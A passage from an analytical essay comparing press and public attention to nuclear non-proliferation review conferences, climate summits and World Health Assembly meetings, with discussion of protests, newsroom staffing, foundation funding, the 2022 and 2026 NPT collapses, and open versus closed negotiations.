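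Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN all reported the change to the Doomsday Clock. The announcement binds nobody and involves no negotiation, only a few experts in a room with a model of a clock. It gives editors one number, one picture and a comparison with last year. The press covers the announcement even when the Clock doesn't move, as in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

Publishing a number is not enough to attract public attention. According to Lowry, the British media ignored the American disclosure of 4,717 warheads in 2015, and most readers don't know whether that is a lot. But a reader who has never heard of the Doomsday Clock's panel can still tell that 85 seconds to midnight is bad, and worse than 89.

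The Clock is an imperfect comparison because it has not been purely nuclear since 2007, when the panel began to take climate change into account. The panel now also considers biological threats and artificial intelligence. The Clock is also nearly eighty years old, so some of its coverage may be due to its fame rather than its simplicity. The GPMB's first report suggests that a simple number can draw coverage without fame, since the Board was little known in 2019 and newspapers in several countries still reported its estimate of deaths. Stories about both were usually brief, because a reporter can pass on an alarming number without explaining what the experts want governments to do.

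### Summits without leaders, and an assembly with two

Leaders do not seem essential to the coverage COPs receive. Ministers and officials ran most of the early summits, and Copenhagen in 2009 was the first to attract more than a hundred leaders. Yet COPs raised climate coverage in the first decade of the German study by about as much as in the decade that included Copenhagen. The early summits were also small. The first, in Berlin in 1995, had about 4,000 participants, roughly as many as a World Health Assembly.

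Germany hosted three of the summits in that first decade, so its newspapers had a domestic reason to cover them and, in 1995 and 1999, a speech by their own chancellor to report. This makes the German test weaker than it looks. In French broadcasting, environmental coverage rose more during COP29 in Baku than during COP28 in 2023, even though Emmanuel Macron attended COP28 and stayed away from COP29, as did the leaders of the United States, China, India and Germany. The smallest rise of the last four summits came during COP31, which 96 leaders attended. Other events complicate this comparison too, because floods had killed more than 200 people around Valencia two weeks before the Baku summit and France was in the middle of a quarrel with Azerbaijan. But the summits would rank very differently if the number of leaders determined coverage.

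Climate diplomacy also has a meeting that draws little public attention. Every June, many of the same negotiators spend about two weeks in Bonn preparing for the next COP. Like COP, the Bonn talks are held every year and address the same danger under the same treaty, but leaders do not attend, negotiators make few final decisions, and the host city does not change. Specialist publications follow the talks closely and most other outlets barely mention them, although no published count seems to confirm this. Public concern about climate change is evidently not enough to make every meeting about it news.

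The World Health Assembly has several of the features that might explain a COP's coverage. It is annual, open and attended by thousands, and it can attract national leaders. WHO's *World Health Assembly opens in Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) lists President John Dramani Mahama of Ghana and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez of Spain among the first day's speakers. The UN Secretary-General, the president of Syria and the prime minister of Barbados sent video messages. These speakers were much more senior than those at the NPT conference, which was ending in New York the same week.

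But leaders come to the Assembly as guests. They give a speech and leave, while health ministers and officials handle the resolutions. At Copenhagen and Paris, the leaders' presence suggested that they might settle something, and at Copenhagen some of them negotiated the final text themselves. A prime minister's visit to the Assembly may make news in Spain without drawing attention to the meeting elsewhere. The quiet Assemblies of 2009 and 2016 suggest that an annual date, open sessions and a few thousand participants are not enough to attract wide public attention, even during an outbreak.

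### What the comparisons can separate

None of the seven features is necessary. The Clock involves no leaders, the 1995 NPT conference was not annual, and the Nuclear Security Summits were mostly closed. The nearest thing to a requirement is having either people whose presence is news in itself or a result that an outsider can grasp at once. All the well-covered nuclear events had at least one of these. The 2000 NPT conference arguably had such a result and still got little coverage, so having one of the two does not guarantee attention.

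Changing the host country draws more public attention, but most of the measured increase is in the host country. Open sessions and a shorter timetable seem to help very little. For COPs, the effects of frequency, size and the rank of attendees can't be separated, because the summits have been annual from the start and began to draw crowds and leaders while public interest in the climate was also growing. The German estimates increased most in the decade of the Paris summit, when attendance, leaders' participation and public interest were all rising together.

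The NPT review conference could provide a cleaner test of the effect of rank with little extra effort. If the leaders of the five nuclear powers opened the 2031 review in person and the rest of the conference stayed as it is, most other features would be the same as in 2026. A rise in articles about the conference would then be good evidence that rank affects coverage. It would be harder to increase the number of articles that discussed nuclear weapons without mentioning the leaders' other business, and the Nuclear Security Summits suggest that the conference might not do so.

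## Differences in the public, the press and the problem outside the meeting

A UN meeting on disarmament once prompted the largest political demonstration Americans had ever held. On 12 June 1982, a few days after the UN General Assembly opened a special session on disarmament in New York, a crowd filled Central Park to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. The Arms Control Association gives a police estimate of more than 750,000 people by mid-afternoon and puts the final number at a million. Chapman and Kramer (1982) reported more than half a million in *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally*, an article for a student newspaper in Michigan.

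The marchers wanted little from the special session itself, which the organisers had used to set a date for the march. The speakers included Randall Forsberg, according to WNYC (2015), New York's public radio station. Forsberg's campaign called for a freeze on both superpowers' arsenals, which only the US and Soviet governments could agree to. Coretta Scott King, the civil rights leader, told the crowd that its message had to reach "the White House and Capitol Hill". The delegates left in July without agreeing on the disarmament programme they had come to write.

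No NPT conference has drawn a comparable crowd. On 2 May 2010, the day before that year's conference opened, more than 15,000 people rallied in Times Square and marched to a plaza opposite the UN, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2010), which took part. In 2026, survivors of the atomic bombings led a procession about 100 metres long through New York, as Bernama's *A-Bomb Survivors March In New York Ahead Of Nuclear Treaty Review Confab* (2026) reports.

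| Date | Meeting | City | Size of the march or rally | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | UN special session on disarmament | New York | 500,000 to 1 million | Reporters and police |
| December 2009 | COP15 | Copenhagen | 80,000 | Climate campaigners |
| May 2010 | NPT Review Conference | New York | More than 15,000 | A participating group |
| September 2014 | UN Climate Summit | New York | 310,000 | The organisers |
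| April 2026 | NPT Review Conference | New York | About 100 metres long | A news agency |
| November 2026 | COP31 | Antalya | More than 7,000 | Police |

The biggest climate march in the table was held before a one-day leaders' meeting that the UN Secretary-General had called in New York, not at a COP. Climate Action Network's *Conservative Crowd Count* (2014) gives the organisers' figure, and IISD (2014), which reports on environmental negotiations, gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000. The Copenhagen figure, which Grist reprinted, comes from the same organisers.

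### What a movement adds

Climate summits get covered even without large marches. *Thousands rally against COP31 as climate talks hit midpoint* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the rally in Antalya as the summit's largest demonstration up to then, but the crowd was about half the size of the one in Times Square in 2010. *Massive march in Brazil marks first big UN climate protest in years* (Fernández Barrio and Ahmed, 2025) reports that there were no major protests outside the talks between Glasgow in 2021 and Belém in 2025, because Egypt, Dubai and Azerbaijan had little tolerance for demonstrations. Yet of the last four summits, Azerbaijan's raised environmental coverage in French broadcasting the most. In Germany, a climate protest added only about a fifth as much coverage in its week as the opening of a COP did.

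Campaigners probably contribute more through their permanent organisations. About 1,700 delegates from non-governmental organisations attended the 2010 NPT conference, while COP30 had more than 12,000 observers. Many of the COP30 observers are paid to react to each draft, so reporters can always find somebody to quote. Nuclear campaigners have fewer people to spare for a long meeting. Miyano noticed in *Unbridgeable gap within NPT Preparatory Committee, Part 2* that fewer campaigners and reporters were present by the second week of a preparatory meeting in 2025. Both groups may have left for the same reason, or the reporters may have left because there were fewer people to interview.

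It is unclear why the nuclear movement never returned to its 1982 size, even though Russia's threats over Ukraine revived the fear behind it. Psychologists have hardly studied the question. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* describes a review that screened tens of thousands of papers and found 256 empirical ones on the risk of nuclear weapons, with almost none from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. Astrid Kause, who led the review, says that little of this work is about what motivates people to become nuclear activists, whereas climate researchers have studied activism much more.

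Pandemic preparedness has never had a mass movement, although health issues can produce one. In 1989, AIDS activists took over the stage at the opening of an international conference in Montreal and demanded a say in research and faster access to drugs. They already had the disease or knew people who did, and they could name the agencies and companies that were keeping them waiting. People saved by preparedness will never learn that it saved them, so they have little reason to organise.

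The people who marched against nuclear weapons in 1982 were trying to prevent something that had not happened to them, so a lack of direct experience can't fully explain why pandemic preparedness draws so little protest. But the marchers had a short demand and two governments to direct it at. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's seven requests of 2019 concerned budgets, coordinators and exercises. Hardly any politician opposes being prepared, so the problem is neglect, which is hard to march against. After COVID-19, bereaved families in Britain campaigned for a public inquiry and got one, but they wanted to know what had gone wrong. Some of the most visible demonstrations about the Pandemic Agreement have been by its opponents, who rallied in Geneva in 2024 because they believed it would give WHO power over national governments.

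### Reporters and who pays them

No full count of specialist reporters exists for any of these subjects, but a few American newsrooms give an idea of the scale. *The Washington Post and the tragic decline of newspapers* recounts that the Post announced in late 2022 that it would have more than 30 journalists working on climate. In February 2026 it laid off 14 of its climate journalists. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* puts this at 74 percent of the desk, which implies that about five were left. CBS News laid off its last climate reporter in April. National Public Radio (NPR) dissolved its climate desk in May and moved the remaining eight reporters and editors to its national desk. Legal Planet's *NPR Cut Its Climate Desk* (2026) lists 33 climate reporters still working at local public radio stations.

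Even after these cuts, climate reporters seem to outnumber nuclear reporters comfortably. According to Outrider Foundation's *Davis Winkie Named Outrider Fellow at CNN* (2026), CNN hired Winkie in June 2026 as a fellow of the foundation to cover national security and nuclear threats. Winkie had previously covered nuclear threats for USA TODAY, in a fellowship that the foundation also arranged (Outrider Foundation, 2025). Two of the country's largest news organisations therefore got the same nuclear specialist, both with the foundation's help. Defence and science correspondents also write about nuclear weapons, some of them often, so a count of dedicated jobs understates the expertise available.

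Global health is harder to compare. Large newsrooms have many health reporters, but most cover medicine, hospitals and insurance, and few follow WHO. Foundations also pay for some global health reporting. The Gates Foundation, for example, has funded global health and development coverage at the Guardian and NPR.

Much of the detailed reporting on nuclear and health meetings comes from small specialist outlets. Arms Control Today follows the NPT from one review to the next, PassBlue covers the UN, and Health Policy Watch, a news site in Geneva, covers WHO's negotiations. Their reporters know which paragraph a government is blocking and why, so a newspaper correspondent who arrives late can catch up by reading their coverage. But most of their readers already follow the subject, so these outlets do little to bring a meeting to anyone else's attention.

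Specialist reporters affect how newsrooms cover a subject. Nieman Reports says that news organisations with climate or environment reporters are much more likely to connect extreme heat to climate change, although organisations that care about the climate are also more likely to hire such reporters. Their effect on the amount of coverage is less clear. Climate makes up only 0.55 percent of reporting by the top American news organisations, a share that has changed little in 40 years even as climate desks have opened and closed.

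A summit does not seem to need many specialist reporters to get coverage. Inside Climate News' *About a Dozen Environment Reporters Left at Top 5 U.S. Papers* appeared around the time the New York Times closed its environment desk in 2013. Yet Wozniak and colleagues found that COPs clearly raised climate coverage in American newspapers in the years that followed. Political and foreign correspondents can cover a summit, and news agencies supply stories to outlets that don't send a reporter.

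Nuclear reporting probably depends more on specialists, because it is slow and expensive. Tara Copp of the Associated Press spent months persuading American officials to let her into nuclear laboratories, factories and missile silos, with grants from Outrider and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The two foundations had begun funding wider nuclear coverage by the agency in 2023, and the agency kept editorial control, according to Outrider Foundation's *Outrider announces nuclear security reporting initiative in collaboration with the Associated Press* (2023).

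Grants also seem to have supported some of the scarce general reporting on the 2015 NPT conference. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.N. Nuclear Conference Collapses Over WMD-Free Zone in the Middle East* (2015) covers the conference from its opening to its collapse and quotes Iranian, Russian and South African delegates. The fund's website presents it as part of a project on the Marshall Islands. The article is probably the Washington Post report that Boardman quoted when he complained about the lack of coverage.

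### MacArthur's withdrawal

Foundations can also stop funding a field. The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $100 million to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020 and estimated that it provided about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups in the field. It then decided to stop because it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had set. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 grantees, experts and funders, covers ten core organisations that received final grants meant to keep them stable. Nearly half had found some replacement money, and most worried about whether they could carry on as before.

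The evaluation did not measure news coverage, so the effect on the press can only be inferred. MacArthur mostly funded the people reporters call. Its final grants included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, and the Monterey Institute, whose experts appeared in four newspaper and magazine stories on the 2010 conference. If such organisations cut staff, general reporters will have fewer people who can explain a draft text at short notice.

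MacArthur's withdrawal may reduce coverage of the 2031 conference, but it can't explain why NPT conferences already get little. The 2015 conference got the least coverage in Meier's count, and it took place at the start of the period in which MacArthur was spending that $100 million. The money didn't create a public following either. According to the evaluation, the field's main strength was producing publications and events, and it had not engaged the public in building political power for its aims.

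### A story about home

Climate change is also slow and, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, often invisible, so most people do not experience it first hand. Reporters can still write about it in terms their readers recognise. Floods and heat waves happen in specific places, scientists publish a global temperature figure every January, and the Paris Agreement requires every member to set a national target and update it every five years. During a summit, a journalist in almost any country can therefore ask whether the government is keeping its own promise. At the UN meeting in Antalya, one of the march's organisers complained about domestic policy, saying that Turkey was opening new coal mines and had no plan to give up fossil fuels.

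Local harm doesn't determine how much newspapers write about a problem, though. *Media Coverage of Climate Change* (Barkemeyer, Figge and colleagues, 2017) compared coverage in 113 newspapers from 41 countries in 2008. Australian papers averaged 3.9 articles mentioning climate change per issue and German papers 1.58, while the one Philippine paper averaged 0.2, although typhoons regularly devastate the Philippines. Newspapers wrote more about climate change in countries with effective regulation and less where unemployment had risen. Exposure to climate risk was not among the main influences on coverage.

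Many of the poorer countries were represented by a single newspaper, sometimes an English-language one, so comparisons between individual countries are shaky. But visible harm was not enough to raise coverage in 2025 either. Worldwide climate coverage fell that year even though a heat wave killed more than 24,000 people in Europe, according to the SPIKE Center. A summit gives editors a reason to want a climate story, and disasters and national targets seem to matter mainly because they make that story easy to write.

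The NPT gives reporters much less to write about. Most of its members keep their main promise by not building nuclear weapons, and their continued compliance isn't news. In the countries that do have nuclear weapons, secrecy limits what reporters can learn. The United States did not reveal the exact size of its current stockpile until the 2010 conference, when it gave a figure of 5,113 warheads.

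Nuclear danger used to be closer to daily life. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, recalls drills in which American schoolchildren hid under their desks. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from tests in the atmosphere drifted across countries and got into milk. Parents worried about it, scientists measured it, and newspapers could report the local reading. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. By reducing fallout, the treaty protected people's health but also made nuclear danger less noticeable in daily life.

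A nuclear meeting can still be a local story where people remember the harm. In 2015 the Chugoku Shimbun, a regional paper in Hiroshima, had a staff writer in New York covering atomic bomb survivors' trip to the NPT conference (Tanaka, 2015, *A-bomb survivors arrive in New York as NPT Review Conference opens*). It also sent two reporters aged 15 and 16, who described the conference by video to young colleagues at home (Yamamoto, 2015, *Junior writers covering NPT Review Conference report from New York*). When the talks collapsed, Okata and Murakami (2015), in *NPT Review Conference collapses*, gathered survivors' reactions in Hiroshima. Other newspapers neglected the same conference, so its length, delegates and result do not by themselves explain the difference in coverage.

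Pandemic preparedness is also hard to cover because its successes leave nothing to photograph. In 2018, years of work helped South Korea contain an imported case of MERS, and no outbreak followed. Failures are visible, but by then reporters are covering the outbreak rather than the preparations. Rankings such as the Global Health Security Index can give reporters a local angle in quiet years, and the World Health Assembly could perhaps make more use of them. At present, a reporter can't easily go to Geneva each May and ask whether a particular country is better prepared than a year earlier.

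### Whether editors are right

Editors may be right that most of the neglected meetings change too little to deserve more coverage, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. The history of the NPT gives this view considerable support. The best-covered conference, in 1995, made a legally binding decision, while newspapers wrote little about the disarmament steps of 2000, which the United States disowned within five years. But in 2010 they wrote much more about an agreement whose plan for a Middle East conference was never carried out.

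In 2015, Richard Norton-Taylor regretted that the NPT was missing from the British election campaign. His remark suggests a milder version of this explanation, in which the low coverage starts with the politicians. If no party is arguing about a treaty, a political editor has no dispute to report.

Lowry replied to the general neglect by calling the conference the most important of the year so far. He wanted the British media to cover how the nuclear powers modernise their own weapons while telling other states not to acquire any. This is a good reason to report on nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that the meeting would change anything. A better reply is that editors missed a step towards the TPNW in 2015. As the conference collapsed, Beatrice Fihn, who led the main international campaign against nuclear weapons, said that the rest of the world should now start a process to prohibit them,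 and the treaty followed two years later. An editor could answer that the treaty has not removed any warheads.

Climate summits are a bigger problem for the argument, because newspapers cover them even when little is expected. Halfway through COP31, the Straits Times carried a report that nobody expected a major breakthrough, and the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, told reporters that no single COP could "magic this crisis away". Editors may think the next COP could matter because past ones have occasionally produced major treaties, but the World Health Assembly has occasionally produced them too, and it is less well known than that reasoning would suggest.

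Some editors also seem to judge stories more by their novelty than by how many people they affect. The American Press Institute's *Looking past a hot story* quotes Covering Climate Now as saying that newsroom bosses increasingly find the climate story "stale, played out, predictable".

To separate merit from the other explanations, researchers would need to measure a meeting's importance independently of its coverage. They could ask specialists before each meeting how likely it was to change national policies, then check five years later whether it had. If editors judge importance correctly, a nuclear review and a climate summit with the same score should get similar coverage. If the summit still gets several times as much, reporters, campaigners or local angles must account for some of the difference.

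Staff changes offer another test, because a newsroom can lose its specialists while the meeting stays the same. The Washington Post dismissed most of its climate desk between COP30 and COP31, while the New York Times kept a dedicated team. If the Post's coverage of the summit fell much more than the Times's, the meeting's merit can't be the only thing that determines coverage. The comparison would have to use the summit's share of each paper's coverage, since the Post laid off almost half of its newsroom. Winkie's fellowship allows a similar check on a newsroom that gained a specialist, by comparing USA TODAY's articles on the NPT conferences of 2022 and 2026 with those of a newspaper that had no nuclear reporter in either year.

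The Stanley Center, an American foundation that trains reporters on nuclear issues, surveyed journalists and editors for *Launching the Developing Story Project to foster reporting on nuclear weapons issues* (2025). The respondents said that the subject lacked funding and seemed too technical, and that newsrooms gave it low priority because they believed audiences were not interested. A newspaper could test that belief by showing a story on a review conference to a random half of its website's visitors, showing the other half an ordinary foreign story in the same place, and counting how many people read each one.

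## What a crisis does to attention, and what attention does to negotiations

Editors who think nuclear diplomacy bores readers might reconsider when nuclear weapons are already front-page news. The last two NPT review conferences were good tests of this. The first took place in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the second in spring 2026, two months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Both wars raised questions that the treaty is meant to address, such as nuclear threats and the safety of nuclear plants. News outlets covered both conferences, but mainly at the beginning and end, and mainly as developments in the wars.

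### August 2022

The opening of the 2022 conference did get press coverage. The next morning Salisbury CND (2022), a local British disarmament group, found "lots of coverage" and listed France 24, Sky News, the Metro and the Guardian. Its report is more credible because disarmament groups usually complain that the press ignores these meetings. Carnegie Endowment's news digest *UN Chief Warns World is One Step From 'Nuclear Annihilation'* (2022) included stories by the Associated Press and Reuters. About a week after the opening, Simon Tisdall complained in the Guardian that politicians and the media had paid the conference so little attention that readers could easily have missed it, but that is too strong as a description of the opening day.

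The coverage was mostly about the danger of nuclear war and the quarrel with Russia. The Associated Press led with a warning by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, that humanity was one misunderstanding away from annihilation. Reuters led with conciliatory written messages from Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. CNN covered the conference in its live blog on the war, where *US secretary of state calls on Russia…* (Hansler, 2022) reported that Antony Blinken had accused Russia of "reckless, dangerous nuclear saber rattling". A reader could follow all this without learning that 191 countries had met in New York to review how they were carrying out a treaty.

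The story also competed with other major news. On the evening of the opening, Biden announced that an American drone had killed the leader of al-Qaeda, and the next day Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan, which infuriated China.

In *Another View of the NPT Review Conference*, Hallam (2022), an Australian disarmament campaigner who attended the month-long meeting, recalls little mainstream media coverage of it. He is not an ideal witness. He also writes that the Pentagon went to its second-highest state of alert that spring, although the White House said at the time that it saw no reason to change alert levels. But his impression and the Salisbury group's list could both be right if reporters came for the opening and then left.

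Reporters returned for the end of the 2022 NPT review conference. Lederer (2022), in *Russia blocks final document approval at UN nuclear treaty conference*, accurately reported for the Associated Press that Russia had blocked the document because it objected to criticism of its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, gave specialist readers the same explanation.

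Most of what happened in between was harder to report, but some of it mattered more. Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, describes how Egypt and the United States reached early agreement on wording about a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, the issue over which the 2015 conference had failed. The draft would also have committed the United States and Russia to pursue a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, before it expired in 2026. No other disarmament commitment in the text had a deadline. Every government except Russia's was ready to accept the draft, though most were disappointed with it. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, so the draft's contents turned out to be at least as newsworthy as Russia's reason for blocking it.

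### Spring 2026

Reporters had a dispute to cover almost as soon as the 2026 conference began. The opening session broke down after 32 minutes, according to PassBlue. The non-aligned states had nominated Iran as one of 34 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, and the United States objected. Iran would probably have won a vote. To avoid one, the objecting governments formally dissociated themselves from the decision and let the election go ahead, as Elbahtimy explains.

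Both big news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, led with this clash. The Reuters story, *US, Iran clash at UN after Tehran gets nuclear non-proliferation role* (Brunnstrom, 2026), has one paragraph on the conference, and most of the rest covers the two countries' accusations, the war and Iran's latest proposal to end it. The Associated Press story, which the American television station WSB-TV published as *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program* (2026), covers the treaty better. It reports Guterres's appeal for disarmament and explains what the nuclear powers promised to do, but only in its last few paragraphs, which editors often cut.

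The closing story was much the same. *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026) opens with the failure and the sparring between the United States and Iran. It reports that even a "watered-down" document failed, but not what governments had taken out of it. One of the removed passages concerned keeping human control over nuclear weapons. During the conference, Alice Saltini, an expert on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, had told PassBlue that agreement on this was possible because the wording was so broad. According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), Russia alone had opposed such wording in earlier drafts.

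The war in Iran made the conference more visible on two days, but reporters covered the conference as another place where the United States and Iran were fighting. The European Leadership Network noted afterwards that the lack of a final document got most of the attention. This evidence comes from a selection of stories rather than a count, and nobody seems to have repeated Meier's six-newspaper search for either year. Sorting the results of such a search into stories about the war, the quarrel and the treaty would show how much attention the treaty itself gained.

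Both conferences collapsed late on a Friday, the 2026 one just before an American holiday weekend. This bad timing probably had little effect on news coverage, since the 2010 conference also ended on the Friday before that holiday and was well covered.

### How the 2026 text failed

Do Hung Viet, the president of the 2026 conference, tried to avoid a last-minute collapse by circulating a draft early and keeping it short. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight as he removed whatever governments could not accept. He told the closing session that he had wanted "to make everyone equally unhappy", according to the United Nations.

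At midnight, as the last day began, Do issued what looked like a final version. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), Do had removed the previous draft's paragraphs on North Korea and on American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries, along with the UN nuclear agency's safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear powers to present and discuss reports on their own conduct with the other members in every review cycle. The new version required this only in the next cycle, and in a private session.

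The paragraph on Iran, which said the country could never acquire nuclear weapons, was still in square brackets, meaning it was not yet agreed. The American delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that Do had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Both governments were using the text to settle who had been in the right in the war.

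When the delegates met again at about five in the afternoon, Do could either formally submit the draft or withhold it and announce that there was no agreement. Submitting it would have forced Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to object openly. He withheld it and told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus because he had never put the text forward. He wanted to stay neutral. The American delegate blamed Iran anyway and said it had held the other members "hostage".

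As a fallback, the United States proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, with China's delegate rejecting it as a selective approach to a package. The conference was the third in a row to end without agreement on substance.

The bracketed paragraph was only part of the problem. Chatham House argues that if Iran had not been the breaking point, another issue might have been, since South Korea was unhappy that the text no longer mentioned North Korea and the dispute over the Ukrainian plant was unresolved. Elbahtimy found that even many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the weakened draft passed.

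Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues, even if they can't ignore them. Chatham House makes a similar argument and cites 1985 as proof that governments can do better. Nuclear arsenals were then near their Cold War peak, and Israel had destroyed a reactor in Iraq, but the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated and the conference agreed on a declaration. On the last night, a dispute between Iran and Iraq, which were at war, nearly prevented the agreement, but the conference settled it by agreeing to print both countries' statements. However, neither superpower was a party to that war, whereas in 2022 and 2026 one of the warring parties was a nuclear power whose consent the conference needed.

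If review meetings followed this advice, they might reach agreement more often, but they would probably lose the coverage they now get. The news agencies' opening and closing stories in 2026 were about Iran, and Reuters seems unlikely to lead with a dispute over reporting cycles.

### Health meetings during and after COVID-19

COVID-19 drew wide public attention to the World Health Assembly in May 2020. The disease had killed more than 300,000 people by the time WHO held the meeting, which was online for the first time and cut to two days, 18 and 19 May. At the opening, Xi Jinping promised $2 billion to fight the pandemic. That night Donald Trump published a letter threatening to stop American funding permanently unless WHO committed to major improvements within 30 days. Governments also argued about whether to invite Taiwan.

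The 2009 Assembly also took place during a pandemic, but the meeting had no visible effect on coverage in the five European countries that Reintjes and colleagues studied. The 2020 Assembly differed partly because of the scale of the disease, but also because of a public fight between the two most powerful countries. Its main decision was a resolution, with more than 130 sponsors, that asked for an independent evaluation of the international response. The resolution passed without objection, but much of the reporting treated it as part of the argument over whether China had hidden the outbreak.

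The pandemic drew more attention to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's (GPMB) past warning than to its new requests. Its 2020 report, *A World in Disorder*, calculated that the world would need 500 years to spend as much on preparedness as it was losing to COVID-19. But the Reuters headline was about world leaders failing to heed earlier warnings, so the report helped make the Board's 2019 warning famous. The 2021 report, *From Worlds Apart to a World Prepared*, dealt mainly with the unequal distribution of vaccines. It appeared in late October, five days before the Glasgow climate summit opened, when the pandemic was still killing thousands of people a day.

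A month later the Assembly held a special session to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. WHO had named the Omicron variant three days before the session opened. Governments were closing their borders to travellers from southern Africa, and South Africa complained that they were punishing it for reporting the variant quickly. The treaty was meant to deal with this problem, since countries have little reason to share information about a pathogen if they are punished for doing so. An editor could have used the session to explain the border closures, but most readers wanted to know whether their vaccines still worked, and they couldn't learn that from a decision to start negotiations.

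The later steps took place after most people had stopped thinking about the pandemic.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Special session of the Assembly | Governments agree to negotiate a treaty |
| September 2023 | First UN leaders' meeting on pandemics | A declaration, despite written objections from eleven countries |
| May 2024 | World Health Assembly | Negotiators miss their deadline and get another year |
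| May 2025 | World Health Assembly | Governments adopt the Pandemic Agreement without its annex |
| May 2026 | World Health Assembly | Governments delay the annex |
| 25 September 2026 | Second UN meeting on pandemics | The declaration is not adopted until October |
| October 2026 | UN General Assembly | The declaration passes with three votes against |

The press reported widely on the agreement's adoption in May 2025. The delay to its annex a year later was harder to cover, because reporters first had to explain why nobody could sign the treaty without the annex. Nobody appears to have counted the coverage, but missing the deadline doesn't seem to have caused any leader trouble at home, which may be the best available sign that public attention had faded.

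Speakers gathered for the UN meeting on 25 September 2026, but the General Assembly didn't adopt the declaration until the following month, after they had left. Newspapers that covered the speeches therefore had no decision to report. The three votes against the declaration gave reporters some conflict to cover, but when a climate summit ends in a dispute, thousands of journalists are still there.

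The GPMB's timing was better that year. It launched *A World on the Edge* on 18 May 2026, just after news of an Ebola outbreak, whereas its 2019 warning came in a quiet month. An outbreak makes a report on preparedness topical, but it also occupies the health reporters who would cover the report. The report also had to compete with the World Health Assembly that week. Counting how many of the week's Ebola articles mentioned the Board could show which effect was stronger. The NPT's experience suggests that few did.

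### Pressure and posturing

Campaigners who want more coverage of these meetings usually assume that it would improve the results. They argue that governments behave better when people are watching. A delegation can block a popular text in private without consequence, but if newspapers name it, its allies and voters may ask why. According to Elbahtimy, no delegation wants others to see it as the only spoiler, and a president who tables a widely supported draft can use this fear to make the last objectors give in. Publicity also discourages inaction, because a leader who has promised a result on television can't easily come home without one.

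The political scientist David Stasavage made the main argument on the other side in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), using a formal model of bargaining. In his model, the public cannot tell whether a negotiator shares its interests, so open talks give the negotiator a reason to take a tough position just to look loyal.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a minister can accept a compromise worth 6 to the country or hold out for a deal worth 10, with a 40 percent chance of getting it and nothing otherwise. Holding out is worth 4 on average, so behind closed doors the minister takes the compromise. In open talks, voters see the concession but can't tell whether a better deal was available, and some suspect a sell-out. If looking weak reduces the compromise's value to the minister from 6 to 3, the minister holds out instead, and the country is worse off on average.

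Secrecy also has a drawback in the model. A minister who cares more about a particular industry than about the public could accept a deal worth 2 to the country and tell voters that nothing better was possible. Stasavage therefore doesn't recommend closed talks in general. Openness is more valuable the more reason the public has to doubt whose side its negotiators are on.

The 2022 NPT conference gives some support to both arguments. By the third week its main committees could not agree on their reports, so the president, Gustavo Zlauvinen, asked a small group of countries to negotiate on disarmament and non-proliferation at Finland's mission to the UN. The group produced a text that 190 countries could accept. Mukhatzhanova judges that small groups are the most efficient way to find common language on contentious issues.

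Fear of exposure also seems to have affected Russia, but not enough to change its position. Mukhatzhanova thinks the Russian delegation was waiting for the conference to collapse over something else. When nobody else had objected by the last morning, it had to act alone. Its delegate claimed that many others were unhappy with the text too, but none of them came forward. Public pressure may well have kept other disappointed governments from objecting, but it could not make Russia accept criticism of a war it was still fighting.

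Do's decision in 2026 makes that conference a poor test of public pressure, because he never forced anyone to object. Judging by Russia's behavior in 2022, Iran and the United States would probably not have backed down if he had. Each would have been defending a position it also defended at home, and might even have welcomed the publicity.

The 2026 drafts show the danger of closed talks more clearly. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything in public, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. Non-nuclear states and campaigners had more reason to distrust these governments than to distrust anyone else at the talks, so by Stasavage's reasoning, openness would have been most useful here. Smaller delegations had already complained in 2022 that they could not find out what the small groups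 were doing. Hallam had trouble meeting diplomats that year because campaigners sat four floors above them and the daily government briefings had mostly stopped.

### Copenhagen and Paris

The Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 had about as much publicity as a negotiation can get. More than a hundred leaders came, and campaigners had spent two years presenting it as the last chance to save the climate. On the second day the Guardian published a leaked draft that the Danish hosts had prepared with a few other governments. Developing countries were furious, partly about its contents and partly because they had not known the draft existed. The leak destroyed much of the trust the hosts needed to run the talks.

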